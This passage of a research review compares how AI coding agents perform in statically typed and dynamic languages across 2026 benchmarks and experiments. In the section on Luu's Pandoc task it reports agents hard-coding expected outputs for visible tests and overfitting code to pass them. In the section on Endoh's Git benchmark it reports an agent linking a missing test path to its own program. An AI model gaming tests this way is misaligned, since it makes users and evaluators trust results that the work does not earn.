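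The figures come from different problems in each language, so they don't show that Claude is better at Elixir. A DeepSeek model wrote the solutions, starting from real code, and then wrote problems to match them. For Elixir and 13 other languages, the researchers translated leftover problems from more widely used languages, using Python problems for Elixir.

They then removed easy problems. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempted every problem ten times, and the researchers discarded those it solved every time. This works less well in a language the smaller model barely knows. Suppose it solves an easy problem 98 per cent of the time in Python and 80 per cent of the time in Elixir. The chance that it succeeds ten times in a row is

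Python: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82  
Elixir: 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The filter would then discard 82 per cent of such problems in Python but 11 per cent in Elixir. A strong model can solve the easy problems that remain, which raises its Elixir score. The success rates in this example are invented, but Chou and colleagues give this effect as the likely reason top models score higher in languages with little training data. Results from weaker models also fit this explanation. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small older model, solved 48 per cent of the Elixir problems and 19 per cent of the Python ones, which suggests that the Elixir problems were easier.

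Elixir's lead almost disappears in a shorter version of the benchmark. To make it, the researchers dropped problems with fewer than two correct answers across all the models, then chose the remaining problems with the fewest correct answers. Claude Opus 4 scored 65.6 per cent in Elixir, close to its overall average of 64.5, and its highest score was 82.5, in C#. The shorter version isn't a fair comparison of languages either, because choosing problems by how many models solve them tends to even out the scores.

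### Reasoning prompts and typed languages

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, looked for a less direct effect of types. They had GPT-5 mini write a structured outline of each solution's steps, branches and loops. Six other models then wrote the code, with and without the outline, in seven typed and five dynamic languages. They report that the outlines raised the solve rate by 6.27 percentage points in typed languages and 3.18 points in dynamic ones. They argue that types narrow down the possible solutions, and that a precise outline helps a model take advantage of this.

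The scores in the same paper show a much smaller difference. On average across the six models, the outlines raised scores by 5.7 points in typed languages and 4.5 in dynamic ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 6.17 and 3.96 for the same comparison, and one of its tables labels averages over all 12 languages as results for typed languages. The scores imply that each language had 80 problems, so a difference of 1.2 points is about one problem. For GPT-5, the strongest of the six models, the outlines slightly lowered scores in both groups.

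Without outlines, the six models averaged 71 per cent in the typed languages and 72 per cent in the dynamic ones. These similar averages don't establish that types make no difference, because the benchmark itself may affect the scores more than types do. GPT-5 solved 96 per cent of the original HumanEval problems in Python, but only 75 per cent of the Python problems in the multilingual version that Jin and colleagues used. Both use Python, so the 21-point gap must come from the choice of problems, the prompts or the tests.

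### What an agent spends in each language

The tests described so far gave each model one attempt. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) instead tested coding agents in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, which some programmers do to meet their company's targets for AI use. Anderson and Guha had also worked on MultiPL-E.

The experiment used 100 LiveCodeBench problems, chosen at random from the 499 that work in any language. Five models attempted each problem in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. In each run, the agent had up to 40 turns and ten minutes. It could see all the tests and run them with a ready-made script, and it was told in the prompt that no other tests mattered.

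The models solved about as many problems in each language, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. The number of tokens they generated varied more. Wu and colleagues estimated the differences with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that gives every problem its own baseline:

log(tokens) = α + b(problem) + β(language) + ε

Here α is the overall level, b(problem) is how far a problem departs from it, and ε is the variation left over. The term β(language) is zero for Python, so for another language e^β is the ratio of its token count to Python's on the same problem. A ratio of 1.69 means that a problem that takes 1,000 tokens in Python would take about 1,690. The problem baselines, b(problem), are necessary because problems differ so much. Depending on the model, they accounted for 73 to 97 per cent of the variation in token count that language didn't account for.

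| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in OCaml | Cost in Java | Cost in Rust | Cost in OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 62% | 0.85* | 1.07* | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84% | 77% | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 99% | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97% | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 95% | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Each cost is a ratio to Python's cost, and an asterisk marks a difference that may be due to chance. "Solved" means at least one version of the program passed all the tests during the run, even if the agent later broke it.

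The agents could run every test used to grade them, so m is zero here and the solve rates can't show a gain from type checking. Types could still have saved tokens by helping the agents find their mistakes sooner. If they did, the saving for four of the five models was too small to offset the extra tokens that Java, Rust and OCaml needed for other reasons.

Wu and colleagues ran the tests on every version of every program to find out how the models used their tokens. For the three open-weight models, a typical run took 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. Much of the difference came from repairing errors. Longer programs don't explain it, because a typical final program took 272 tokens in OCaml, 276 in Java and 190 in Python.

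Gemma had the most trouble. When it got stuck in OCaml, 92 per cent of the failing versions didn't compile, so its algorithm rarely got tested. In 31 per cent of the steps where it stayed stuck, it went back to a version it had already tried. On one problem it made no progress 14 times in a row, alternating between two broken versions with the same type errors. When it eventually found the error, the algorithm it had been using passed every test. The compiler had reported a real error, but Gemma wasn't good enough at OCaml to act on the message.

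Agents also used Python to work around unfamiliar languages. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27 per cent of the OCaml problems, 19 per cent of the Rust problems and 18 per cent of the Java problems, sometimes for a quick calculation and sometimes for a full draft. On one OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet experimented in Python for 23 turns, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests the first time. In such runs, the agent does much of its reasoning in a dynamic language and uses the typed one only for the final version.

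Gemma wasted tokens differently in Python, where it often kept rewriting programs that already passed all the tests. More than half of these rewrites were cosmetic changes or attempts to make the program faster. The ratios in the table don't show how much long runs like these add to total token use. Counting the tokens from all its runs, including failures, Claude Sonnet used the most tokens per solved problem in Python, about 6,100, compared with 5,600 in OCaml and 4,500 in Rust.

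The small amount of OCaml in training data may not fully explain OCaml's cost, because Rust cost about as much for GLM and GPT-5.5 although there is more Rust to learn from. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, has around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. The companies behind GPT-5.5 and Claude don't publish their training data, but Wu and colleagues assume the proportions are similar.

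Java is the most informative case because there is about as much Java code as Python code. Java still cost 18 to 34 per cent more than Python for every model except Gemma, which suggests that the amount of code is not the only factor. Type declarations may be part of the reason, but Java also requires other code around even a simple program. The later stages of training, in which models learn to reason through problems, may also contribute. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that those stages rely especially heavily on Python.

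## Typed and untyped languages on whole programs and real repositories

Defenders of static types can respond to the results from short problems by arguing that types help more in larger programs. A model solving a contest problem has just written every line itself, while an agent in a large codebase calls functions it hasn't read and changes functions that other files depend on. In the formula for a checker's gain, p should rise with program size because an edit can break code elsewhere, and m should rise because tests rarely cover all of a large program. Several people tested this in 2026, using programs of a few hundred lines, much larger programs, and bug reports from real projects.

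### A small Git clone in 15 set-ups

In March 2026, Endoh had Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, write a simplified version of Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code (*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*). In the first phase, the agent started from an empty directory and wrote four commands. In the second, it added four more. Each time, it received a specification and a test script and was told to make the tests pass.

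Endoh used 13 languages and two additional set-ups. In one, the agent had to fully annotate its Python code and pass mypy's strict mode. In the other, it had to write type signatures for its Ruby code and pass the type checker Steep. Each of the 15 set-ups had 20 trials of both phases, for a total of 600 runs. The costs below are averages for the two phases combined.

| Set-up | Typing | Runs passed | Time, both phases | Time, second phase | Cost |
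|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | Dynamic | 40/40 | 73 s | 40 s | $0.36 |
| Python | Dynamic | 40/40 | 75 s | 42 s | $0.38 |
| JavaScript | Dynamic | 40/40 | 81 s | 45 s | $0.39 |
| Go | Typed | 40/40 | 102 s | 54 s | $0.50 |
| Java | Typed | 40/40 | 115 s | 51 s | $0.50 |
| Rust | Typed | 38/40 | 114 s | 60 s | $0.54 |
| Perl | Dynamic | 40/40 | 130 s | 46 s | $0.55 |
| Python with mypy | Gradual | 40/40 | 125 s | 73 s | $0.57 |
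| OCaml | Typed | 40/40 | 128 s | 47 s | $0.58 |
| Lua | Dynamic | 40/40 | 144 s | 47 s | $0.58 |
| Scheme | Dynamic | 40/40 | 131 s | 64 s | $0.60 |
| TypeScript | Typed | 40/40 | 133 s | 63 s | $0.62 |
| C | Typed | 40/40 | 156 s | 91 s | $0.74 |
| Haskell | Typed | 39/40 | 174 s | 100 s | $0.74 |
| Ruby with Steep | Gradual | 40/40 | 187 s | 82 s | $0.84 |

Endoh reported that the typed languages took 1.4 to 2.6 times as much time and money as the dynamic ones. The 2.6 figure appears to be for Ruby with Steep, relative to plain Ruby. The dynamic languages' advantage also comes entirely from Ruby, Python and JavaScript. The other three dynamic languages, Perl, Lua and Scheme, each cost more than Go, Java or Rust. On average, the six dynamic languages cost $0.48 and the seven typed ones $0.60.

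Part of the gap comes from setting up a project. Ruby, Python and JavaScript needed only a single file, while Rust and TypeScript also needed configuration files. In the second phase, where the project already existed, TypeScript took 1.4 times as long as JavaScript, down from 1.9 times in the first. But the typed languages were still slower in that phase, averaging 67 seconds against 47 for the dynamic languages. Without C and Haskell, the two slowest, the typed average is still 55 seconds.

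The mypy and Steep set-ups keep the language the same, so they show the effect of type checking more directly. With mypy, the agent wrote 326 lines, compared with 235 in plain Python, and its runs cost 50 per cent more. With Steep, the runs cost more than twice as much as in plain Ruby. In the first phase with Steep, the agent ran a tool and read the output about 20 times, compared with 6 in plain Ruby. Endoh suspects that the model is less familiar with Steep than with mypy.

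These runs could show the disadvantages of types but hardly any benefit. The agents could run the tests that determined their scores, so m was zero, and plain Python and Ruby passed every time. Endoh acknowledges that untested parts of the dynamic programs may still contain type errors, but argues that an agent that often made type errors would make logic errors at a similar rate, and that logic errors are the bigger problem. The experiment doesn't test this argument, and Endoh had not examined all the generated code in detail.

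Endoh is a Ruby committer, one of the people who can change the language's source code, and asked readers to keep that bias in mind. Anthropic had also given Endoh six months of free access to Claude. After a reader asked about Elixir, the language with the highest score on AutoCodeBench, Endoh tested it twice. The runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, while Ruby cost $0.38 both times. Two runs are very few, but they don't support the idea that Elixir suits Claude unusually well.

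### A broken test

Three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. In one of the Rust runs, the agent said the tests were wrong. Endoh thought this was a hallucination because all the other Rust trials had passed. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) repeated that explanation, along with one reader's objection to simply counting the Rust and Haskell failures as bugs, since strict type systems exist to catch errors early.

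The agent was probably right about the tests. Dan Luu, who had earlier reviewed the studies on human programmers, examined the benchmark in August 2026. He reports in *What's the best programming language for coding agents?* that one test tried to run a program at a path that did not exist, so it failed regardless of what the agent had written. A later agent, working in Go, got around this by linking the missing path to its own program. The test then passed, but the link stayed in place, so from then on the test ran the Go program whichever language it was supposed to check.

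According to Luu, the Rust runs that failed did so only because the benchmark scored them before the link existed. Those failures are therefore not evidence about Rust's type system, nor are later passes on that test evidence about the other languages. The fault affects the times and costs less because they come from the agents' own sessions, though some agents may have spent time on a failure they couldn't fix by changing their program.

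Luu also criticised a comparison by Martin Alderson, which Google's AI summary had cited as evidence that dynamic languages use fewer tokens. Alderson counted the tokens in solutions from Rosetta Code, a website with answers to the same small tasks in many languages. Solutions in C used 2.6 times as many tokens as those in Clojure, a dynamic language, and solutions in J, a very terse language, averaged only 70. Luu objected that a 70-token program involves hardly any work, so the result may not carry over to larger programs.

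### A decompressor and a document converter

Luu then ran larger tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first task was to write a complete decoder for zstd, a widely used compression format, from its published specification. The agents had no internet access and did not see the tests. Luu tried mainstream languages, obscure ones and assembly, each at the medium and ultra effort settings. At ultra, an agent can keep working for hours on a hard task.

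Before looking at the results, Luu wrote down three predictions. Luu was 95 per cent confident that the claimed overall advantage of dynamic languages would not hold, and 98 per cent confident that J would lose its lead. Luu also predicted, with only 60 per cent confidence, that typed languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort because errors might reach the model sooner. Luu had doubts about this because Codex, in Luu's observation, often makes the same mistake every time it compiles Rust and then has to fix it.

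At medium effort, excluding the obscure languages, models tended to write more correct decoders for less money in dynamic languages. At ultra effort, the results were mixed. A couple of typed languages did best, and typed languages outnumbered dynamic ones among the better results, but neither group was consistently faster. J's advantage disappeared, as Luu expected. The second guess has some support, but many of the ultra scores were too close to perfect to distinguish the languages well.

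Decoders tended to be cheaper and more correct in languages with more code on GitHub, though the correlation was weak to moderate. This fits the training-data explanation, but popular languages also tend to have better tools, which could explain it too.

The second task was to rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats such as Markdown, LaTeX and HTML. The agents could see some tests, and Luu held others back for scoring. Scores on the visible tests alone would have been misleading, because some agents recognised a test's input and wrote the expected output directly into the program. Others fitted their code so closely to the visible tests that it was hard to say whether they had cheated. Several passed every visible test with programs that Luu called "uselessly brittle". When Luu told the agents that hidden tests existed, their scores on the visible tests fell and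 their scores on the hidden tests rose.

Agents that see all the tests can fit their programs to them, which casts doubt on the pass rates from such experiments, including Endoh's and the one by Wu, Anderson and Guha. Luu raised this objection to the Wu, Anderson and Guha experiment. A program fitted to its tests can be wrong as easily in a typed language as in a dynamic one, because the type checker accepts a hard-coded answer of the right type.

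The scores for the Pandoc programs did not capture memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Luu had an agent look briefly for these errors in the C and C++ versions, and it found some in every C program and in all but one of the C++ programs. A similar check of the zstd decoders had found none. C and C++ are both statically typed, but their type systems allow such errors, while Rust's ownership rules prevent most of them. Luu estimates that finding and fixing the errors would have made the C and C++ versions much more expensive than the Rust version. Stricter type systems may therefore help partly by preventing faults that ordinary tests don't check for.

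After the two tasks, Luu was a little more confident that dynamic languages are not meaningfully better for language models. Two tasks can refute a universal claim but are too few to rank the languages, whose order can change with a small change in the task. Coding agents had built most of the set-up. Luu had them fix over 100 faults, counting each affected language separately, and expected there to be more. Such faults could easily be mistaken for differences between languages. The Rust agents had no access to Rust's usual formatting and style tools, the Haskell agents were told to avoid a standard library for handling bytes, and the Zig agents had a very old version of Zig, another typed language. In the assembly condition, agents wrote C and submitted the compiler's output.

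For a third task, Luu asked agents to implement a board game with ambiguous and contradictory rules, and they scored about zero in every language. Their difficulty was working out what the rules meant, which type checking doesn't address.

The zstd task is already too easy for newer models. Luu reported in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra passed all the hidden zstd tests in over 99 per cent of runs at medium effort, for about a dollar per run. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 63 per cent for $3.50. Pandoc remained unsolved even after about 14 rounds of work per run. Luu added that failures often came from agent habits that nobody would have predicted from the language, such as the tendency of agents using Clojure to write incorrect code for converting bytes.

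### When the model chooses the language

The Pandoc task comes from *ProgramBench*, a benchmark by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) that also contains a less direct test of types. An agent receives one of 200 compiled programs with its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, and nearly all the originals are in Rust, Go, C or C++. The agent can use any language and never sees the tests.

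The nine models chose Python in 36 per cent of the runs. In a second experiment, the researchers prohibited the language of the original program, and Python's share rose to 51 per cent. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 per cent, and the other four models stayed about the same. If static types were a large advantage at this scale, one might expect scores to fall for all nine models.

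Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to identify which language suits them or the task. The result is weak evidence about types, because some agents presumably moved from one typed language to another, and the rule also made it harder for a model to reproduce source code it remembered from training. Scores were also low, with no model passing all the tests for any program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on only 3 per cent of the programs.

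*MirrorCode*, developed by the research group Epoch AI with the evaluation organisation METR, suits the question better because it fixes the language in advance. Each of its 22 public programs comes in six language versions, which allows a comparison on identical behaviour and tests. However, the regular leaderboard mostly uses Go and Ada, which are both statically typed, so a difference between them would reflect something other than the presence of a type checker.

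MirrorCode also shows that agents can now write much larger programs than Endoh's. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

### Bug reports from real projects

Unlike writing a new program, even a large one, tasks in the SWE-bench family of benchmarks require an agent to fit in with years of other people's decisions. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and a copy of the project from before its developers resolved that issue. After the agent edits the code, the benchmark runs one set of tests that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and another set that passed before and should still pass. The first set usually includes tests that the developers wrote along with their fix. The agent doesn't have those tests, so m can be greater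 than zero.

The original SWE-bench covers only Python. Kabir Khandpur built SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team to extend it to nine other languages, with 300 tasks from about 40 projects. Khandpur chose popular projects, discarded those that were difficult to build or slow to test, and checked each task by hand. As a baseline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted every task with a spending limit of $2.50:

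| Language | Typing | Tasks | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Typed | 43 | 25 | 58% |
| Java | Typed | 43 | 23 | 53% |
| PHP | Dynamic | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Ruby | Dynamic | 44 | 19 | 43% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | Mixed | 43 | 15 | 35% |
| Go | Typed | 42 | 13 | 31% |
| C and C++ | Typed | 42 | 12 | 29% |

Typed languages are at both the top and the bottom of the table. Leaving out the mixed group, Claude solved 73 of 170 tasks in typed languages (43 per cent) and 40 of 87 in dynamic ones (46 per cent). With so few tasks, chance alone could move this difference by about 13 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one in either direction.

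The choice of projects probably affects the results a lot. In Rust, Claude solved all 5 tasks from the command shell Nushell but only 2 of 7 from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code. In Go, it solved 2 of 14 from the web server Caddy, which supplied a third of the Go tasks. With a different web server, Go might have ranked in the middle of the table.

Although the projects are large, the developers' fix changed 10 lines in the median task, and in nearly every project the typical fix touched one or two files. People who argue for types usually have wider changes in mind, such as adding a parameter to a function that dozens of files call. Kabir Khandpur notes that issues with clear descriptions and unambiguous tests tend to have short fixes, so the selection method favours small changes.

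*Multi-SWE-Bench* (2025) is larger, with 2,132 tasks in eight languages, including Python, and it treats JavaScript and TypeScript as separate languages. Sixty-eight expert annotators worked on it, and people rated the tasks at three levels of difficulty. SWE-bench Multilingual has no such ratings. Khandpur used the number of lines in the fix as a rough substitute, but it didn't predict the solve rates well. For example, the Rust fixes were longer than average, but Claude did best in Rust.

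A fair comparison of languages on Multi-SWE-bench has to use the same systems in every language. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* collects published results for 82 systems, each a combination of an agent and a model, but only a third of the possible pairs of system and task have a result. If stronger systems attempted the tasks in one language and weaker systems attempted those in another, the average scores would differ even if the languages were equally easy.

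### Equal difficulty and corrected labels

In November 2026, Nazarova used public benchmarks of this kind to compare ten languages: TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Ruby, PHP, Go, Rust, Java, C and C++. On tasks of the same difficulty, agents solved about 65 per cent in both typed and dynamic languages, and 67 per cent in Python. Agents did no better in TypeScript than in JavaScript on any of three benchmarks after Nazarova's team corrected the language labels.

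Nazarova is the chief executive of Evil Martians, which does a lot of work in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The company also made the framework's official benchmark for coding agents, and it would benefit from a finding that Ruby loses nothing by being dynamically typed. It has published its runs and scripts, so others can check the analysis. The tie also agrees with the baseline results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which come from people with no obvious interest in Ruby.

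Difficulty has to be taken into account because benchmarks don't contain the same mix of easy and hard tasks in each language. Suppose an agent solves 80 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones, whatever the language. If 70 per cent of the Ruby tasks are easy but only 30 per cent of the Go tasks are, the raw solve rates are

Ruby: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 per cent  
Go: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 per cent.

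In this invented example, Ruby appears to lead by 16 points, but both languages score 60 per cent if easy tasks are given half the weight in each language's score. A difference in the mix of tasks could just as easily hide an advantage for static types as create an apparent one for dynamic languages.

If static types make an issue easier to fix, matching tasks by how hard people rate them hides part of that benefit. A Rust task rated "medium" might have been "hard" in Ruby, but it would be compared with Ruby tasks rated "medium". Matching by the number of lines in a fix has a similar problem, since typed and dynamic languages may need different amounts of code for the same change.

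Python's 67 per cent is also hard to compare with the rest. SWE-bench Multilingual has no Python tasks, so the figure must come from a different collection. The best-known Python collection is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tests are flawed and that its tasks have increasingly leaked into training data. If models have seen more of the fixes for the Python tasks than for the others, Python's score will be too high for reasons unrelated to types.

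JavaScript and TypeScript should again be the best pair for isolating the effect of types, but the result can depend on how each project is labelled. SWE-bench Multilingual groups the two languages together. Within that group, Vue, Docusaurus and Babel are written mainly in TypeScript, and Preact, Axios and three.js mainly in JavaScript. With the tasks divided this way, and two from a mixed-language project left out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4 of 15 TypeScript tasks (27 per cent) and 10 of 26 JavaScript tasks (38 per cent).

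Babel is hard to classify because its developers moved it to TypeScript after years of writing it in JavaScript, and much of its test material is still JavaScript. Claude solved none of its five tasks. Counting those tasks as JavaScript raises TypeScript's rate to 40 per cent and lowers JavaScript's to 32 per cent, which reverses the order. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, but the reversal shows why Nazarova's team had to check the labels before comparing the two languages, as Ray's team did in its GitHub study.

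Even with perfect labels, TypeScript and JavaScript projects differ in their maintainers, tests and histories as well as in types. A project's developers may have moved to TypeScript because the code had become hard to manage. No benchmark of existing issues can separate the effect of types from these other differences, because nobody assigned languages to the projects at random.

Any difference between typed and untyped languages is harder to detect in newer models because they fail fewer tasks. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* lists a score of 89.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, as measured by Anthropic. That leaves about 31 unsolved tasks, an average of four or five for each of the seven language groups in the table.

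The agents in these comparisons also rarely checked types. Nazarova found that they ran the TypeScript compiler in only one in ten TypeScript runs. The tie between TypeScript and JavaScript is therefore mostly evidence about how reading annotations affects a model, and only weak evidence about how well a model can use type errors as feedback. In a separate experiment with 104 runs on one Rails app, the company told some agents to run a type checker. They did, and solved about as many tasks as the agents working in plain Ruby.

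## The same language with and without a type checker

Researchers can avoid the differences between JavaScript and TypeScript projects by keeping the language, code and tasks the same and changing only whether the agent sees type errors. Any difference in solve rate then comes from the checker or from chance. Python and Ruby suit such experiments because their type checkers are separate tools, and programs run the same way without them.

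An agent can still read a project's type annotations when the checker is off, and they can save it a lot of reading. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), which presents a tool for adding types to Python code, measured how much code a model would need to read to work out the type of one parameter from the functions around it. The average was about 1,830 tokens, compared with 26 for a type hint. A hint is only useful if it is roughly right, and 48 per cent of the tool's automatic hints matched the correct type exactly.

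Turning only the type checker on or off therefore measures the effect of its feedback, but not of the information in the annotations. Adding annotations and a checker to an unannotated program measures both effects together, along with the work of keeping the annotations up to date. In 2026, a team at Meta ran the first kind of experiment and Evil Martians ran the second.

### Meta's experiments

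The developers of Pyrefly, a Python type checker from Meta, tested whether a checker helps agents finish tasks. They described their results at the PyCon US conference in May 2026 (Pyrefly's *Talk: Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* is the transcript). Agents attempted the same tasks with and without a checker, and tests determined whether they had succeeded. The team also counted the agents' steps, such as searches and edits, and measured how long they took.

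The tasks came from MetaSWEBench, an internal benchmark based on Meta's code, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses open-source projects such as Django, SymPy and Matplotlib. The exact figures below are from bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026).

| | MetaSWEBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Type coverage | Generally high | Generally low |
| Checker | Pyre | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3 |
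| Success rate | Rose from 79.6% to 83.9% | No meaningful change |
| Steps | 21% fewer | No meaningful change |
| Time | 14% less | No meaningful change |

On Meta's own code, the checker reduced failures by about a fifth, from 20.4 to 16.1 per cent of tasks. That 4.3-point drop would be p × m × r in the formula for a checker's gain. If the agents could turn 70 per cent of the programs with type errors they would otherwise have missed into correct ones, such programs would have made up about 6 per cent of all those they wrote.

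Part of the gain may have come from checks that found no errors. The team noticed that agents without regular feedback fell into "search spirals", verifying things again after every edit. A message reporting zero errors helped them stay on task. The formula doesn't include this benefit. According to bernat.tech, agents with a checker also stopped reintroducing old bugs while fixing new ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, type errors often distracted the agents from their task. Low type coverage can leave an agent with many irrelevant errors and few useful ones. Suppose an agent has to fix how `total` rounds a price, and the checker reports an unresolved import and a missing attribute elsewhere in the file. Both errors predate the agent's work, and fixing them won't make the rounding test pass. If `total` has no annotations, the checker also has little to report about the agent's own edit.

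The Pyrefly team attributes the difference between the benchmarks to type coverage. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differed in checkers, models and projects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Comparing runs with and without a checker within each benchmark is more reliable because the other conditions stayed the same. The team lists two follow-up experiments that would help: repeating the internal test with a different checker, and testing only the better-annotated projects from SWE-bench.

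Neither the transcript nor the recap gives the number of runs or a margin of error. The standard error of a difference between two solve rates, s₁ and s₂, measured in n₁ and n₂ separate runs, is

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ ).

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The difference between 79.6 and 83.9 per cent would meet that threshold with about 620 runs in each condition, or fewer if the analysis compares results task by task. The team also tried several ways of showing errors to the agents, so if the published figure is for the most successful one, some of the gain may be luck.

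The team has a stake in the answer, since it promotes Pyrefly on a page called *Catch type bugs in code your AI agent writes*. But it reported a gain with the older checker and none with Pyrefly, which makes the negative result more credible.

### One Rails app in three versions

Nazarova's team at Evil Martians started with a single dynamically typed Rails app. In 104 runs, agents worked on it in plain Ruby, with RBS (Ruby's own notation for types), or with Sorbet. They solved 58 per cent of the tasks in plain Ruby and 57 to 61 per cent in the typed versions. In the typed runs, the type tools took up 20 to 28 per cent of the agents' time. If all of that time was additional, those runs took 25 to 39 per cent longer than they would have without the tools.

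The experiment is too small to show whether types had a moderate effect on the solve rate. If Nazarova's team split the runs evenly, each version had about 35. The standard error of a difference between two versions is then

√( 0.58 × 0.42 × (1/35 + 1/35) ) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 23 points either way. The true effect would have to be around 30 points for an experiment of this size to have a four in five chance of detecting it. Combining the RBS and Sorbet runs narrows the margin only to about 20 points. Detecting a gain as small as Meta's 4.3 points with the same reliability would take about 2,000 runs per version.

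These estimates treat the runs as independent. If the agents attempted the same tasks in every version, the real margins of error may be somewhat narrower. All the tasks also involved one app, so even a precise result might not apply to other Rails projects.

The Rails solve rates therefore don't contradict Meta's, because they are compatible with a gain of 4 points, a much larger gain or a substantial loss. The two teams also changed different things. Meta's agents could read the annotations in both conditions, and their software ran the checker for them. In the Rails app, the annotations and the checker were introduced together, and the agents had to run the tools themselves.

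The results on time are harder to reconcile, since Meta's agents finished 14 per cent faster with a checker. The difference in set-up may explain this too. An agent has little extra work if it gets errors automatically and the code is well annotated, but more if it must run tools and maintain annotations. Endoh's agents, which had to write annotations from scratch for mypy and Steep, also took much longer than they did in plain Python and Ruby.

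Nazarova found that agents spent under 1 per cent of their time on type errors, which is another reason to expect little benefit from a checker. One agent spent 13 minutes on a single check in a web browser, longer than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in 12 Rails runs. Finding those errors sooner could hardly have made the agents faster. However, this measure leaves out type errors in code that the tests never run, because the agent spends no time on them.

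Evil Martians has a stake in Ruby and the Pyrefly team has a stake in type checking, which could bias them in opposite directions, but neither team found that type checking had a large effect on solve rates.

### How often agents check types unprompted

A type checker can't help an agent that doesn't run it. Nazarova's team found that agents called the TypeScript compiler in only one run in ten. That figure may understate how often they saw type errors, because a project's build command can run the compiler too. But the team also found that agents ignored a plugin that gave Claude Code access to a language server, a program that analyses code in the background and supplies an editor with errors, definitions and references.

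Amazon has data on many more sessions. Its code editor, Kiro, has a diagnostics tool that gives agents the errors a developer would see underlined. Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* analyses about 1.5 million conversations by Amazon employees from January to June 2026. The table shows how often each Claude model chose to use the tool at least once, and how many errors it found per file when it did.

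| Model | Conversations with a check | Errors per checked file |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 7.7% | 3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 2.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 1.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 14.6% | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 22.3% | 1.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 1.2 |

Newer models don't consistently check more often. Opus 4.8 used the tool in half as many conversations as Opus 4.6. Kiro also changed its prompts and other software during this period, so not every difference comes from the models.

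Unresolved imports, which aren't type errors in the narrow sense, were the largest group of reported errors for every model, at roughly a third for most and over half for Opus 4.7. Some of these may have appeared only because a library wasn't installed. Feedback also varied by language. With Opus 4.6, the tool found at least one error in 26.7 per cent of Java files, 8.6 per cent of TypeScript files, 4 per cent of Python files and 1.6 per cent of JavaScript files. Kiro attributes the low JavaScript figure to weak analysis, not better code.

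An agent may not run a type checker even if it has been told about it. Kyle Into, who works on Pyrefly, put instructions for using the checker in a "skill", a file that an agent can consult when it seems relevant. In PyCon DE's *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, Into reports that Claude seldom ran the checker, even when the skill's description said to use it every time. Claude ran the checker reliably after Into repeated the instruction in the project's general instructions for agents.

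Agents' habits also depend on the task. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) studied a different use of language servers, giving three Claude models both text search and a language server that could find definitions and references. The models used the language server for at most 6 per cent of their searches when they had to find the file that needed changing. When they had to list every call to a function, they used it about half the time without being told to.

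The models lost little by ignoring the language server when finding files. With it as the only search tool, Opus 4.8 used 6 per cent more tokens than with text search and Sonnet 4.6 used 118 per cent more, while Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, used 26 per cent fewer. The language server was more precise than text search for listing calls to a function. In one Python library, every call Opus reported using the language server was real, compared with 76 per cent using text search, but both methods missed about a third of the calls. The advantage was greater when function names were less distinctive. The language server helped a lot in a TypeScript project with common names such as `html` and `stream`, but not at all in another with distinctive names.

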